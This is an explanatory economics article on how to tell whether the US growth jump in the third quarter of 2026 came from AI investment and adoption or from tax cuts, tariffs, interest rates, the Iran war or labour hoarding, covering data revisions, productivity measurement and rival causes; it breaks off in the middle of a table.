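# Attributing a sudden US growth acceleration to AI rather than to policy or other shocks

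## What is being attributed, and the record since 2022

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. The figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), which revised third-quarter growth up from a first estimate of 3.4%. Attributing this acceleration means working out how much of it each possible cause produced. The candidates include the building of data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), the use of AI at work, tax cuts, deregulation, tariffs, interest rates, a war with Iran and the ordinary business cycle. Economists estimate the shares indirectly because nobody can rerun the quarter with one cause removed.

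Budgets and interest rates depend on what caused the acceleration. The boost from a burst of spending fades, while a technology that makes each hour of work more productive adds to incomes and tax revenue for years. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that faster productivity growth can repair the public finances without the full pain of spending cuts, and Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh has said it may hold down inflation and leave room for lower interest rates. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares the official forecasts for Congress, included an explicit assumption about AI and productivity in its February 2026 baseline. A change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth moves the projected federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years.

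### Who credits what

The White House credits the president. Its 30 November press release, *Packed Airports and Record Holiday Sales Cap a Week* (2026), described the economy as "roaring under President Donald J. Trump". Trump and his advisers argue that tariffs, deportations, tax cuts and deregulation will raise growth, as Reuters reported in October in *US growth boosted by AI, but no sign of a turning point* (2026). Trump has said that his policies could at least double the economy's trend growth rate, which economists put at around 2%. A single quarter of 4.3% growth is consistent with that claim but is weak evidence for it. Growth also reached 4% in the second quarter of 2025, then fell to 0.2% by the end of that year, according to figures charted for Axios in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

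Others credit AI investment. The day after the first estimate, the economist Dean Baker (2026) wrote in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that rising business investment and consumption were the main drivers of growth, and that AI was largely behind both. Brown linked the later upward revision to the AI buildout, software and consumer spending. Andrew Husby of the bank BNP Paribas was more guarded, saying that AI was supporting the economy, "though it's not the only thing driving economic growth" (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Baker's own figures support Husby's view, since they include an 11.7% annual rate of increase in defence spending, which Baker attributes to the Iran war. The Bureau of Economic Analysis named faster investment and an upturn in government spending among the main reasons growth sped up between the second and third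 quarters.

A third group credits neither AI nor the administration, though its members are mostly explaining a different development, the rise in output per hour worked since the pandemic. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes that rise to the end of labour hoarding. During the pandemic recovery, firms kept more workers than their output required, which lowered measured productivity, and productivity recovered as they let the surplus go. Luck tested this explanation across industries. According to a Chinese summary of his work, 虎嗅网's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), pandemic hoarding helped to explain which industries improved, but none of six measures of AI exposure did. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judged AI's effect on aggregate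 productivity to be small so far and thought that the pickup probably reflects factors older than the spread of generative AI. Some officials told Reuters much the same, and pointed to practices that businesses had to adopt during the pandemic, such as mobile ordering.

These sceptics disagree about what did happen. According to Luck, growth in capital slowed. But International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) cites Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the gain to increased investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. If part of that investment went into data centres, AI did contribute, though not by making work more efficient.

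The public argument covers both a jump in GDP growth that has lasted one quarter and a rise in productivity growth that has lasted several years. An explanation of one may not explain the other. For instance, Luck's labour hoarding could account for most of the productivity record since 2022 without explaining why GDP growth nearly doubled in the summer of 2026.

### The basic measures

**GDP growth at an annual rate.** Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a period, and real GDP is GDP adjusted for price changes. US statisticians publish quarterly growth as an annual rate, which is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year. If output rises from 1,000 to 1,010 in a quarter, it has grown by 1%, and the annual rate is 1.01⁴ − 1, or about 4.1%. The third-quarter rate of 4.3% therefore means that output rose by about 1.06% in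 three months, compared with 0.55% in the second quarter. The acceleration between the two quarters is roughly half a percent of one quarter's output.

**Labour productivity** is output per hour worked. If a bakery makes 1,000 loaves in 100 hours one year and 1,030 loaves in 101 hours the next, its productivity rises from 10 to 10.2 loaves an hour. That 2% gain is roughly the 3% growth in output minus the 1% growth in hours. The official series usually covers the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms and government. In the third quarter of 2026, output in that sector grew at an annual rate of 3.7% and hours at 0.1%, so productivity grew at 3.6%, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data in the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Those data predate the upward revision to GDP. Productivity therefore accounted for almost all the growth in the sector's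 output. Economists who spoke to Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) linked the flat hours to weak hiring and a slowly growing labour force.

**Total factor productivity (TFP)** growth is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the growth in labour and in capital, each weighted by its share of income. It therefore excludes gains in output per hour that come from buying more equipment. If a bakery's output grows by 3%, its hours by 1% and its ovens by 4%, and 60% of its income goes to labour and 40% to capital, then labour explains 0.6 points of the growth (0.6 × 1) and capital explains 1.6 (0.4 × 4). The remaining 0.8 points are TFP growth. A better recipe would raise measured TFP, but so would running the ovens longer, so some economists use a version that also removes an estimate of how hard firms are working their staff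 and machines. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's version grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, which Luck uses as evidence against the AI explanation.

A **shock** is a change in policy, technology or prices that is not a response to the current state of the economy. If a central bank normally cuts its interest rate by a quarter of a point when unemployment rises by half a point, but this time cuts it by a full point, the extra three quarters of a point are a shock. Only the shock is useful for measuring the effect of interest rates, because the effects of the usual cut are mixed with those of the slump that prompted it.

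The **counterfactual** is what would have happened without the cause in question. If the economy grew at 4.3% and would have grown at 3.5% without AI, then AI contributed 0.8 percentage points. The 3.5% is always an estimate, since nobody observes it. A common mistake is to use the previous quarter's 2.2% instead, which assumes that nothing else changed over the summer.

### Three ways in which AI can raise growth

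The statement that AI is driving growth can mean at least three things, and they have different consequences.

The first channel is demand. A company that builds a data centre pays builders, electricians and equipment makers, and their output counts towards GDP as they produce it, whether or not anyone makes good use of the building. This channel has the clearest evidence in the 2026 figures. Rainey reported from the first estimate that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. Part of that spending went abroad, because firms import many of the chips, and part displaced other activity. Baker describes builders outside the data-centre business who cannot find construction workers, and home building fell at a 3.3% rate.

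AI can also raise productive capacity, which is what the economy can produce with the people and hours it has, if firms adopt the technology and get more done with it. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, divided firms into three groups in an interview for 冯's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Some are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI but have no extra output yet. Most have not adopted it on any scale, and perhaps a tenth have learned how to use it and gained a great deal. Furman expects the rest to follow and thinks productivity growth could rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. That would be a large change, though well short of the 10% economic growth that some in Silicon Valley imagine. For now, he regards AI mainly as a source of demand.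 The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, but that the effect is not clear in aggregate data.

Expectations are the remaining channel. Investors who believe that AI will be profitable bid up share prices, and shareholders who feel richer spend more. Baker argues that this kept consumption growing at a 3.8% rate in the third quarter, given that total wages had risen by only 0.6% over the year after inflation. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since households were also drawing on their savings, as Baker notes. The effect can also reverse even if data centres work as well as before. On 23 July 2026 the seven largest US technology companies lost about $800 billion of market value as investors worried about the cost of the buildout.

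A hypothetical example shows how much the effects of AI investment, productivity and shareholder wealth can differ. A company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, so GDP rises by $4 billion that year. Two years later, the firms that rent the computers produce an extra $1 billion a year with the same staff. Meanwhile, investors impressed by the plans have raised the company's market value by $50 billion, and shareholders spend two cents of each dollar gained, which adds $1 billion to demand. If the data centre turns out to be useless, the $4 billion and the shareholders' spending will still have happened. Only the extra output from the same staff would let the economy grow faster without higher inflation.

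This is why two readings of the same strong growth can lead to opposite advice on interest rates. Warsh's hope of lower rates rests on the capacity channel. Brown thought the revised GDP figure gave the Federal Reserve more room to raise rates, with consumer prices 3.8% higher in October than a year earlier. Demand that outruns capacity pushes prices up, and there are signs of this near the buildout, where Carollo and colleagues found rising prices for direct inputs to data centres, such as memory chips.

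### The productivity record

Labour productivity is the natural place to look for evidence that AI has already enlarged productive capacity, and its growth has sped up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts that growth at 1.5% a year over the business cycle from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% a year since the last quarter of 2019. Luck, who uses different years, finds 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4% since 2022. The gain is therefore between 0.7 and 1.1 percentage points a year, depending on the years compared.

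Output per hour grew 2.2% a year instead of 1.5%, so by the third quarter of 2026 it was nearly 5% higher than it would have been at the old pace. Furman guesses that AI has added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, roughly a tenth of that gap.

The timing does not favour a large role for AI either. Nonfarm business productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), no faster than the average since late 2019. Adoption of AI at work has been growing quickly, so if it were now the main force behind productivity growth, one would expect the latest year to stand out. Revisions may yet lift the figure. AI's contribution may also have grown while an earlier boost, such as the end of labour hoarding, wore off, which the total alone cannot rule out.

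AI can also raise measured productivity without anyone using it. When orders for data-centre equipment surge, a half-idle factory runs at full capacity and its output per hour rises. Spending booms produce the kind of heavier use of equipment and labour that the Federal Reserve research identified, whether or not AI causes them.

### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

The simplest way to assign credit is to compare growth before and after a cause appeared, which works when only one thing changed. Growth rose by 2.1 percentage points from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, but this tells us only that the effects of AI, policy and everything else add up to 2.1 points. AI could account for 1.5 points, policy for 0.3 and the rest for 0.3, or the AI and policy figures could be swapped. AI could also have added 3 points while tariffs and high interest rates took away 0.9, so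 the observed change does not set an upper limit on AI's effect.

Looking further back does not help much, because the main candidate causes overlap. Tariffs rose steeply in spring 2025 and a large tax law followed that year, when the data-centre boom was already under way.

The effects of some causes also depend on each other. The 2025 tax law rewards companies for investing in capital projects, including data centres. Suppose a company builds $10 billion worth of data centres. Without the tax break it would have built $7 billion, and without AI it would have built only $1 billion, with or without the tax break. Removing the tax break therefore reduces building by $3 billion, removing AI reduces it by $9 billion, and removing both also reduces it by $9 billion. An official who credits the tax law with $3 billion and an analyst who credits AI with $9 billion are both right, but their figures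 cannot be added because the same $3 billion is counted in both.

Economists need information beyond the growth rate to attribute an acceleration, and each method adds a different kind. Checking successive data releases and dating the change establishes how much acceleration there is to explain. Counting AI spending in GDP, after subtracting imports, measures the direct part of the demand channel. Growth accounting splits productivity growth into contributions from labour, each type of capital (including the AI equipment that firms have installed) and TFP, the unexplained remainder. Exposure designs compare industries, firms or places that AI affects to different degrees, and estimate how much more the exposed ones gained. For policy, researchers use narrative identification, in which they read speeches, laws and official records to find tax or interest-rate changes that governments made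 for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy, and then measure what followed. A synthetic control is a weighted average of other countries that tracked the United States closely before the event, and the gap that opens afterwards is an estimate of the combined effect of all specifically American causes.

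## Checking that growth has sped up, and when

Before dividing an acceleration among its causes, an analyst has to establish that it happened, how large it was and when it began. Later data revisions can remove an apparent acceleration, and AI is a poor explanation for one that began before firms were using it.

### Revisions and prices

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP and revises the figure in later annual updates. Economists call each version a vintage. The first appears about a month after the quarter ends, before all the source data have arrived, so BEA estimates what is missing. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at 3.4% on 29 October. The second estimate raised it to 4.3% on 25 November, and the third is due on 23 December.

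President Trump called the October figure fake and demanded an investigation. The economist Justin Wolfers (2026), in *The Whole GDP Conspiracy Falls Apart on One Word. Maybe Two*, used old GDP estimates preserved by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia to check how unusual the revision was. Revisions were at least this large, up or down, in 32 of the previous 239 quarters, about 13%. The revision also looks smaller when it isn't annualized. For every $100 of output in the spring, the October estimate implied $100.84 in the summer and the November estimate implied $101.06.

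If revisions follow a bell curve, Wolfers's count implies that they are typically about 0.6 percentage points. Growth rose by 2.1 points between the second and third quarters, so the December estimate is unlikely to erase the acceleration. Annual updates can change growth figures more. BEA first reported that GDP shrank at a 0.3% rate in early 2025, but its current figures show growth of 0.1%.

Anyone attributing growth should therefore take every number from the same data release. The 37.4% growth in computer investment that Rainey reported comes from the October release. Comparing AI spending from that release with GDP from the November release would understate AI's share, because the revision also raised investment.

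Part of the revision came from prices. BEA measures real output by dividing the dollars buyers spent by a price index. Suppose companies spent $100 billion on software in the spring and $106 billion in the summer. If software prices rose by 4%, real purchases grew by about 1.9%. If prices rose by only 1%, real purchases grew by about 5%.

Something similar happened in November. Growth in current-dollar GDP, which includes inflation, was revised from 5.6% to 6.2%. Real growth was revised up by 0.9 points, and the 0.3 points not explained by the current-dollar revision came from lower estimated inflation. *White House touts 'roaring' economy* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Wolfers traced close to a third of the revision to updated software prices from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which is consistent with that 0.3 points. The consumer price measure in the same release did not change,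 so the price revision came from what businesses and governments buy.

Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. If statisticians count such a feature as an improvement to the product, the extra spending adds to measured real growth. Otherwise, it counts as inflation.

Gross domestic income (GDI) offers a cross-check on GDP. It adds up the income earned from production, including wages, profits and rents. Every dollar spent on output is income for somebody, so GDI should equal GDP, but the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) builds it largely from different records. BEA reports that real GDI grew at 2.3% in the second quarter and 4.4% in the third, the same 2.1-point acceleration as GDP. A fault in the spending data alone would be unlikely to produce that agreement, but a fault in the price data could, because BEA converts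 GDI to real terms with GDP's price index.

Productivity growth is harder to measure than growth in output or hours. *Why Are Initial Estimates of Productivity Growth So Unreliable?* (Jacobs and van Norden, 2016) explains why. Output and hours usually rise and fall together, so productivity growth varies less than output growth, but the errors in early estimates of output and hours do not cancel in the same way. Suppose output growth typically varies by 4 points and productivity growth by 3, while first estimates typically miss by 1.5 points for output and 1 point for hours. If the two errors are unrelated, the typical error in productivity growth is √(1.5² + 1²), or about 1.8 points. That is 60% of the typical variation in productivity growth, while the output error is less than 40% of the typical variation in output growth.

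Early estimates of productivity growth can change substantially. The Times of Oman reported that BLS recently raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1% because output had grown faster than it first estimated. The third-quarter figure of 3.6% may also rise. Nonfarm business produces roughly three quarters of GDP, so if the whole November revision belongs to that sector, its output growth would rise by about 1.2 points. Its productivity growth would then reach about 4.8%, unless BLS also revises hours.

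### One quarter or a trend

Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter but only 2.1% over the year ending that quarter. It also grew at a 2.1% rate in the second quarter, so the two quarters before that must have averaged about 1.4%, slightly below the 1.5% pace of 2007 to 2019.

GDP looks similar. It grew 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third. No quarter since 2023 had been faster than the third, and even if the first quarter of 2026 had matched it, average growth over the four quarters would be below 2.8%. If GDP had grown at its trend rate of about 2% in the first quarter, the average would be 2.2%, which is barely an acceleration.

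The four-quarter average can rise even when growth is slowing. A federal government shutdown held down output in the last quarter of 2025, when growth was 0.2%, and that quarter is about to drop out of the average. Menzie Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (2026) cites a nowcast, an estimate from incoming data, of 2.9% for the final quarter of 2026. Replacing 0.2% with 2.9% adds about 0.7 points to the four-quarter average, although 2.9% would be a slowdown from the quarter before.

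Leaving out the most erratic parts of GDP also helps. Final sales to private domestic purchasers, which some economists call core GDP, combine consumer spending with private fixed investment and exclude trade, inventories and government. They grew by 4.6% in the second quarter, according to BEA, and by 5.8% in the third. Private demand was therefore already strong before the summer. It makes up roughly 86% of GDP, so its pickup accounts for about one point of the 2.1-point acceleration, before allowing for imports. Much of the rest came from changes in inventories and government spending, which often reverse.

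Chinn thinks momentum in demand seems sustained, though the nowcast for core GDP is also 2.9%, half the third-quarter rate. Brown reports that inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in October. Very little data therefore supports a lasting change in GDP growth, whereas the productivity pickup has lasted several years.

### How many quarters it takes to detect a change

Several years of data may still be too few to detect a change in growth. Suppose annualised quarterly productivity growth has a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two thirds of quarters fall within 3 points of the trend. The average over *n* quarters then has a standard error of 3/√*n* points. Researchers commonly treat a change as detected when it is at least two standard errors from zero.

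Estimates of the rise in productivity growth run from 0.7 points (BLS) to 1.1 points (Philip Luck), with a midpoint of 0.9. To detect 0.9 points, 2 × 3/√*n* must be no larger than 0.9. That gives √*n* of about 6.7 and *n* of about 44 quarters, or eleven years. The answer depends heavily on the noise and on the size of the rise:

| Standard deviation of quarterly growth | Quarters to detect a 0.7-point rise | 0.9-point rise | 1.1-point rise |
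|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 33 | 20 | 13 |
| 3 points | 73 | 44 | 30 |
| 4 points | 131 | 79 | 53 |

The right standard deviation depends on the period. Productivity growth swung widely in 2020 and 2021, so a sample that includes those years is noisier than one from the 2010s. As a rough recent comparison, GDP growth in five of the seven quarters since the start of 2025 was 0.1%, 4.0%, 0.2%, 2.2% and 4.3%, a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Five quarters are too few for a reliable estimate, and productivity growth may be less noisy than GDP growth.

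Even 44 quarters give only a 50% chance of detecting a true rise of exactly 0.9 points, because half of all samples will show a smaller rise and miss the threshold. An 80% chance takes about 87 quarters. The calculation also treats the old trend as known, although it is an average of 48 noisy quarters. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the measured rise from 1.5% to 2.2% is about one standard error (0.7 points). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

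The simplest calculation can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that each quarter's noise is independent. If statisticians overstate output in one quarter and get the next one right, measured growth is too high and then too low, and the errors cancel in a longer average. If all the noise were of this kind, the standard error would be 3/*n* instead of 3/√*n*, and seven quarters would be enough. The business cycle has the opposite effect, because it can push productivity in one direction for years. The real series contains both kinds of noise, so 44 quarters is only a rough guide to how long detection would take.

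### Finding the break

An analyst who picks 2022 as the start date because growth looks faster afterwards will overstate the gain and is more likely to mistake a chance rise for a real one. Structural-break tests correct for this. The analyst splits the series at every possible date, measures the difference in average growth each time, and keeps the date with the strongest result. Donald Andrews (1993) calculated how strong that result must be. For a single average, the threshold rises from about two standard errors to about three, which more than doubles the number of quarters needed to detect the same rise.

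These tests also work badly near the end of a series, where there are few later observations to average. Researchers commonly exclude the first and last 15% of the sample as possible break dates. With quarterly productivity data that start in 1947, the tests therefore can't detect a break after 2014. Starting in 2007 moves the cutoff to about 2023 but leaves a shorter record.

Policymakers cannot wait that long, so other methods update an estimate of the trend as data arrive. Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams studied one such method, the Kalman filter, in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (2007), using the data available to forecasters at the time. The filter raises or lowers the estimated trend by a fraction of the gap between actual growth and the estimate. If the estimate is 1.5%, the fraction is 5% and productivity grows by 3.6%, the estimate rises to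 only 1.6%. If growth then averaged 2.4% for good, an estimate starting at 1.5% would reach about 1.9% after three years. They found that a rule of this type closely matched economists' long-run forecasts in the 1970s and 1990s, when experts recognised changes in the trend only gradually.

In *Tracking the New Economy* (2007), James Kahn and Robert Rich added consumption and workers' pay to the productivity data to detect changes in trend productivity growth sooner. Growth theory predicts that a lasting rise in productivity will eventually raise both, while a temporary one will affect them much less. Productivity data alone gave too little evidence of a change in trend, but with the added series their method would have detected the 1990s acceleration within about two years.

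A rough version of that check gives mixed results in 2026. Consumption grew strongly in the third quarter, then stalled in October. Hourly pay after inflation rose by 1.0% over the year, less than half the growth in productivity, and labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Pay may have lagged for this long because the productivity gains are temporary, or because the gains are lasting but more of them are going to owners of capital. In the second case, pay has become a less reliable sign of whether gains will last.

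Another approach assumes that the economy switches between periods of high and low productivity growth and estimates the probability of being in each. Suppose the two rates are 2.5% and 1.5%, quarterly noise has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the odds start even. A quarter with 3.6% growth raises the probability of high growth to only 54%, because such a quarter is nearly as likely under either rate. Only a long run of good quarters can move the probability far.

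The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) put the probability of a high-growth period at the end of 2025 at 57% using labour productivity and 21% using utilisation-adjusted TFP. To see how such a model would have performed during the computer boom, Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster cut off the data at 1997. The probabilities were rising by then but still inconclusive, even though the economy was already in what later proved to be a high-growth period. Because they used revised data, the test understates the uncertainty economists faced at the time. A probability of 57% is therefore consistent with an early boom, but a temporary rise in growth could also produce it.

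### Output or hours

Productivity is output per hour, so it can rise because output grows or because hours fall. In the spring of 2020, it jumped while the economy collapsed. The average rose because restaurants, hotels and shops had sent home many workers whose measured output per hour was low, not because technology had made anyone more productive.

Labour hoarding affects the figures more slowly. Hiring and training are expensive, so a firm may keep staff through a slack period, especially if it has recently struggled to find them. Suppose a warehouse employs 100 people but needs only 96 to ship its 9,600 parcels a day. It ships 96 parcels per worker. If four people leave and the owner does not replace them, the figure rises to 100, a one-time gain of about 4%. The same one-time gain appears if the warehouse keeps everyone and orders grow to 10,000 parcels.

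The employment figures fit the second pattern better. Over three years, the economy grew by about 2.5% a year with almost no employment growth, according to the San Francisco Fed. Employers added an average of 86,100 jobs a month in the first ten months of 2026, up from 9,200 in the same months of 2025, according to Cameron. BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows a loss of 6,000 jobs in November. But unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% over the year, and layoffs were steady in September. Firms have mostly expanded without hiring many people, rather than cutting staff.

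Flat hours could mean that firms are making use of workers they already had. But a shortage of available workers or the use of AI in place of new hires would also hold down hours, so flat hours are not enough to identify the cause.

The size of the gain is more informative. Luck estimates an extra 1.1 points a year, which adds up to about 4% over nearly four years. For hoarding to explain all of it, about one worker in 25 would have had to be surplus at the start. That is a lot, though productivity did fall in early 2022, which is consistent with overstaffing.

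Hoarding explains the fast productivity growth from the low point of 2022 better than it explains how far productivity has risen since the pandemic began. When firms return to normal staffing, output per hour only climbs back to its old path. Yet it is now nearly 5% above its pre-pandemic path, so either firms were already overstaffed in 2019 or something else also raised productivity.

### Dating the pickup against AI

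The timing is evidence against AI having started the pickup. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, February 2026) dates the rise above the pre-pandemic trend from late 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT only that November, and businesses had barely begun to use generative AI. Even in autumn 2023, US Census Bureau surveys found that only about 4% of firms used any AI to produce goods or services (Bonney et al., *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, 2024). Even if those firms were of average size and AI had made them 10% more productive, the economy-wide gain would have been a one-time 0.4%.

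Because of the same timing, Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly has older causes. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026 and found that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all, although adoption was spreading quickly.

This argument concerns generative AI, but companies were using older forms of machine learning for tasks such as recommending products well before 2022. Those systems may have contributed gradually to growth, but the timing does not suggest a sudden contribution. Data-centre investment is more likely to have had an early effect, because new computers raise output per worker in the industries that use them most, even before other firms learn to use AI.

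The timing argument is also limited because a later cause can sustain a pickup that an earlier one began, so the start date is weak evidence of what is causing growth now. Suppose the end of labour hoarding added 1 percentage point to productivity growth in 2023 and nothing in 2026, while AI added nothing in 2023 and 0.7 points in 2026. Productivity growth would be above its old rate in both years and the pickup would have started without AI, but AI would account for all the extra growth in 2026.

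Carollo and colleagues expect AI's productivity effects to be large and persistent, and say growth may rise further as firms learn to use the technology. But this forecast is not evidence that AI has already raised growth. Çakır Melek and Miller found that industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth, though adoption explained little of the overall shift.

More time will help to separate the two explanations, because hoarding can add nothing more to growth once firms have absorbed their surplus workers. Several more years of growth above 1.5% would therefore point to another cause. If growth drops back as staffing settles, the case that AI is sustaining it weakens. In a July note on how to monitor AI's effects, the Federal Reserve (2026) found only limited signs of a broad transformation in output and labour-market data, even as financial markets reacted strongly to AI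 news.

Data-centre construction was booming long before the summer of 2026, so it can explain the acceleration in GDP only if it also sped up. If companies spend $100 billion on data centres every quarter, that spending adds nothing to GDP growth. If they raise it by $10 billion every quarter, it adds a steady amount to growth. The spending speeds up growth only when the increase gets larger, say from $10 billion to $20 billion. The relevant evidence for the third quarter is therefore how much faster AI spending rose than it had in the second, and the same test applies to every rival cause.

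## Listing the rival causes and what each would leave in the data

An analyst who wants to credit AI with the acceleration needs a list of everything else that changed in 2025 and 2026 and could have caused it. The list is most useful if it includes a prediction of how prices, hours, imports and interest rates would have moved if each cause were responsible. The analyst can then drop the causes whose predictions fail badly.

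### Demand, capacity and costs

Economists first ask whether a cause affects spending or production. Jefferson (2026), in *Navigating Economic Shocks*, defines demand shocks as changes that immediately affect spending by households, businesses, governments or foreign buyers without directly changing what the economy can produce. Supply shocks affect production and include gains in productive capacity, such as better ways of working, and cost increases, such as higher oil prices.

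Extra demand raises output and inflation together. Extra capacity raises output and lowers inflation, for a given level of demand. Higher costs lower output and raise inflation.

A small model with invented numbers shows how the rule works and where it fails. Let *d* be the extra spending buyers would do if inflation stayed the same, *s* the extra capacity and *c* the direct effect of higher costs on inflation, all in percentage points. Suppose spending falls by one point for each point of extra inflation, because the Federal Reserve raises interest rates. Suppose also that inflation rises by half a point for each point by which output outgrows capacity. The changes in output (*y*) and inflation (*π*) are then:

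y = d − π

π = ½(y − s) + c

Solving the two equations gives y = (2d + s − 2c)/3 and π = (d − s + 2c)/3. Three points of extra demand raise output by 2 points and inflation by 1. Three points of extra capacity raise output by 1 point and lower inflation by 1. A cost increase of 1.5 points lowers output by 1 point and raises inflation by 1, so if it arrives in the same year as the capacity gain, neither output nor inflation changes. AI could therefore have raised capacity in 2026 while higher oil prices hid the effect in both figures.

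### The causes at work in 2025 and 2026

The tax law President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it (expensing), and temporarily allows the same for some buildings. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) expects the law to raise demand first, as households and companies spend their tax savings. Later it should raise capacity, because companies will own more equipment and people will have more reason to work. Inflation should therefore rise early and ease afterwards.

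Expensing is worth more on assets that companies would otherwise write off slowly. With a 21% tax rate and an 8% discount rate, deducting the whole cost of a $100 million purchase now, instead of in equal parts over five years, saves a company about $2.9 million in today's money. Compared with a fifteen-year write-off, it saves about $8.1 million. Companies write off servers quickly, so expensing should favour long-lived machinery over computers. In the third quarter of 2026, however, investment in computers and related equipment grew about three times as fast as business investment overall.

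The federal deficit is large, at $1.9 trillion or 5.8% of GDP in fiscal year 2026, but growth depends on how much the deficit changes. CBO estimates that the tax law adds $4.7 trillion to deficits from 2026 to 2035, while higher tariffs subtract $3.0 trillion. The projected deficit for 2026 is only $0.1 trillion larger than CBO expected in January 2025, before either policy. Much of the law extended expiring tax cuts, which prevents a tax increase but gives households no more money than the year before. The effect of extra demand also fades quickly. In CBO's central estimate, one extra dollar of demand raises output by 97 cents in the first quarter and 23 cents in the second, and by the fourth quarter output is slightly below where it would otherwise have been.

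The tariff increases that began in spring 2025 raised the average rate from 2.5% to 10%, according to Reuters' *Boston Fed paper says strong productivity blunted tariff inflation impact* (2026). The Supreme Court has since struck down some of these tariffs. Tariffs raise the cost of imported goods and parts, so they should lift prices for a year or two and reduce output. Importers buy early to avoid them, so imports jump beforehand and fall afterwards. In April 2025 the White House exempted computers, servers and semiconductors from the main country-by-country tariffs, so imports of AI equipment should not fall in the same way.

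Immigration restrictions reduce the number of workers, so output and hours should both fall, most visibly in farming, construction and hospitality. The effect on inflation is unclear because there are also fewer customers. The restrictions can also raise measured productivity. CBO notes that the people whom enforcement removes from the labour force have less education and lower productivity than average, so average output per hour rises even if no remaining worker becomes more productive. Losing scientists and engineers lowers productivity, but CBO expects this effect to be slightly smaller.

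The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate three times in late 2025, to a range of 3.5% to 3.75%, and kept it there through the first half of 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Monetary Policy*, 2026). Rate cuts raise demand over the following quarters, starting with home building and cars, so these could have helped growth in 2026. The committee voted 12–0 on 16 September to raise the rate (Federal Reserve, 2026), too late to affect third-quarter growth much. The range was still 3.75% to 4% after the October meeting, when Warsh reported that credit had tightened for some borrowers (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026).

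The conflict with Iran pushed energy prices up sharply in March 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Economic and Financial Developments* (2026). Less oil and gas passed through the Strait of Hormuz, and Xinhua's *Iran war costs U.S. 38 bln USD, says U.S. Congressional Budget Office* (2026) reports that CBO expected short-term Treasury rates to be nearly 0.2 points higher in 2026 as a result. This is a cost shock, so output should weaken while inflation rises. But Mertens (2026), in *SF FedViews*, saw little effect on overall activity by July. The United States produces much of its own oil, and the war also added demand, with the Defense Department spending about $38 billion on it by August, roughly 0.1% of a year's GDP. Saphir's *Iran war puts US companies into wait-and-see mode, Fed report says* found that the conflict was complicating companies' hiring and investment plans,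 and some delayed decisions.

Deregulation and new businesses should raise growth slowly, by adding capacity. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to remove ten rules for each one they add. If deregulation has raised growth, heavily regulated industries such as energy and banking should have sped up first. CBO's January 2026 forecast (CBO 2026) lists the tax law, tariffs, immigration and generative AI as influences on growth, but not deregulation. Business formation picked up earlier, with applications to start a business rising from about 3.5 million in 2019 to about 5.5 million in 2023, according to the US Census Bureau. Many applications never lead to companies with employees, and the companies that do form take years to grow, so business formation fits the gradual productivity pickup better than it fits one strong summer.

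AI needs two entries, because building data centres adds demand while using AI at work adds capacity. Five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) invested about $200 billion in 2024, and their investment may approach $1 trillion by 2027, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). Total private investment, by comparison, is about $5.5 trillion. Using AI at work should lower inflation and raise output with few extra hours worked, first in software, finance and professional services. Other countries that adopt AI should gain as well.

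### The predicted patterns

These predictions describe what each cause would do if nothing else changed. The row on interest-rate cuts refers to those of late 2025, and the September 2026 increase should have the opposite effects.

| Cause | Output | Hours | Inflation | Interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensing | Up | Up | Up, then easing | Up |
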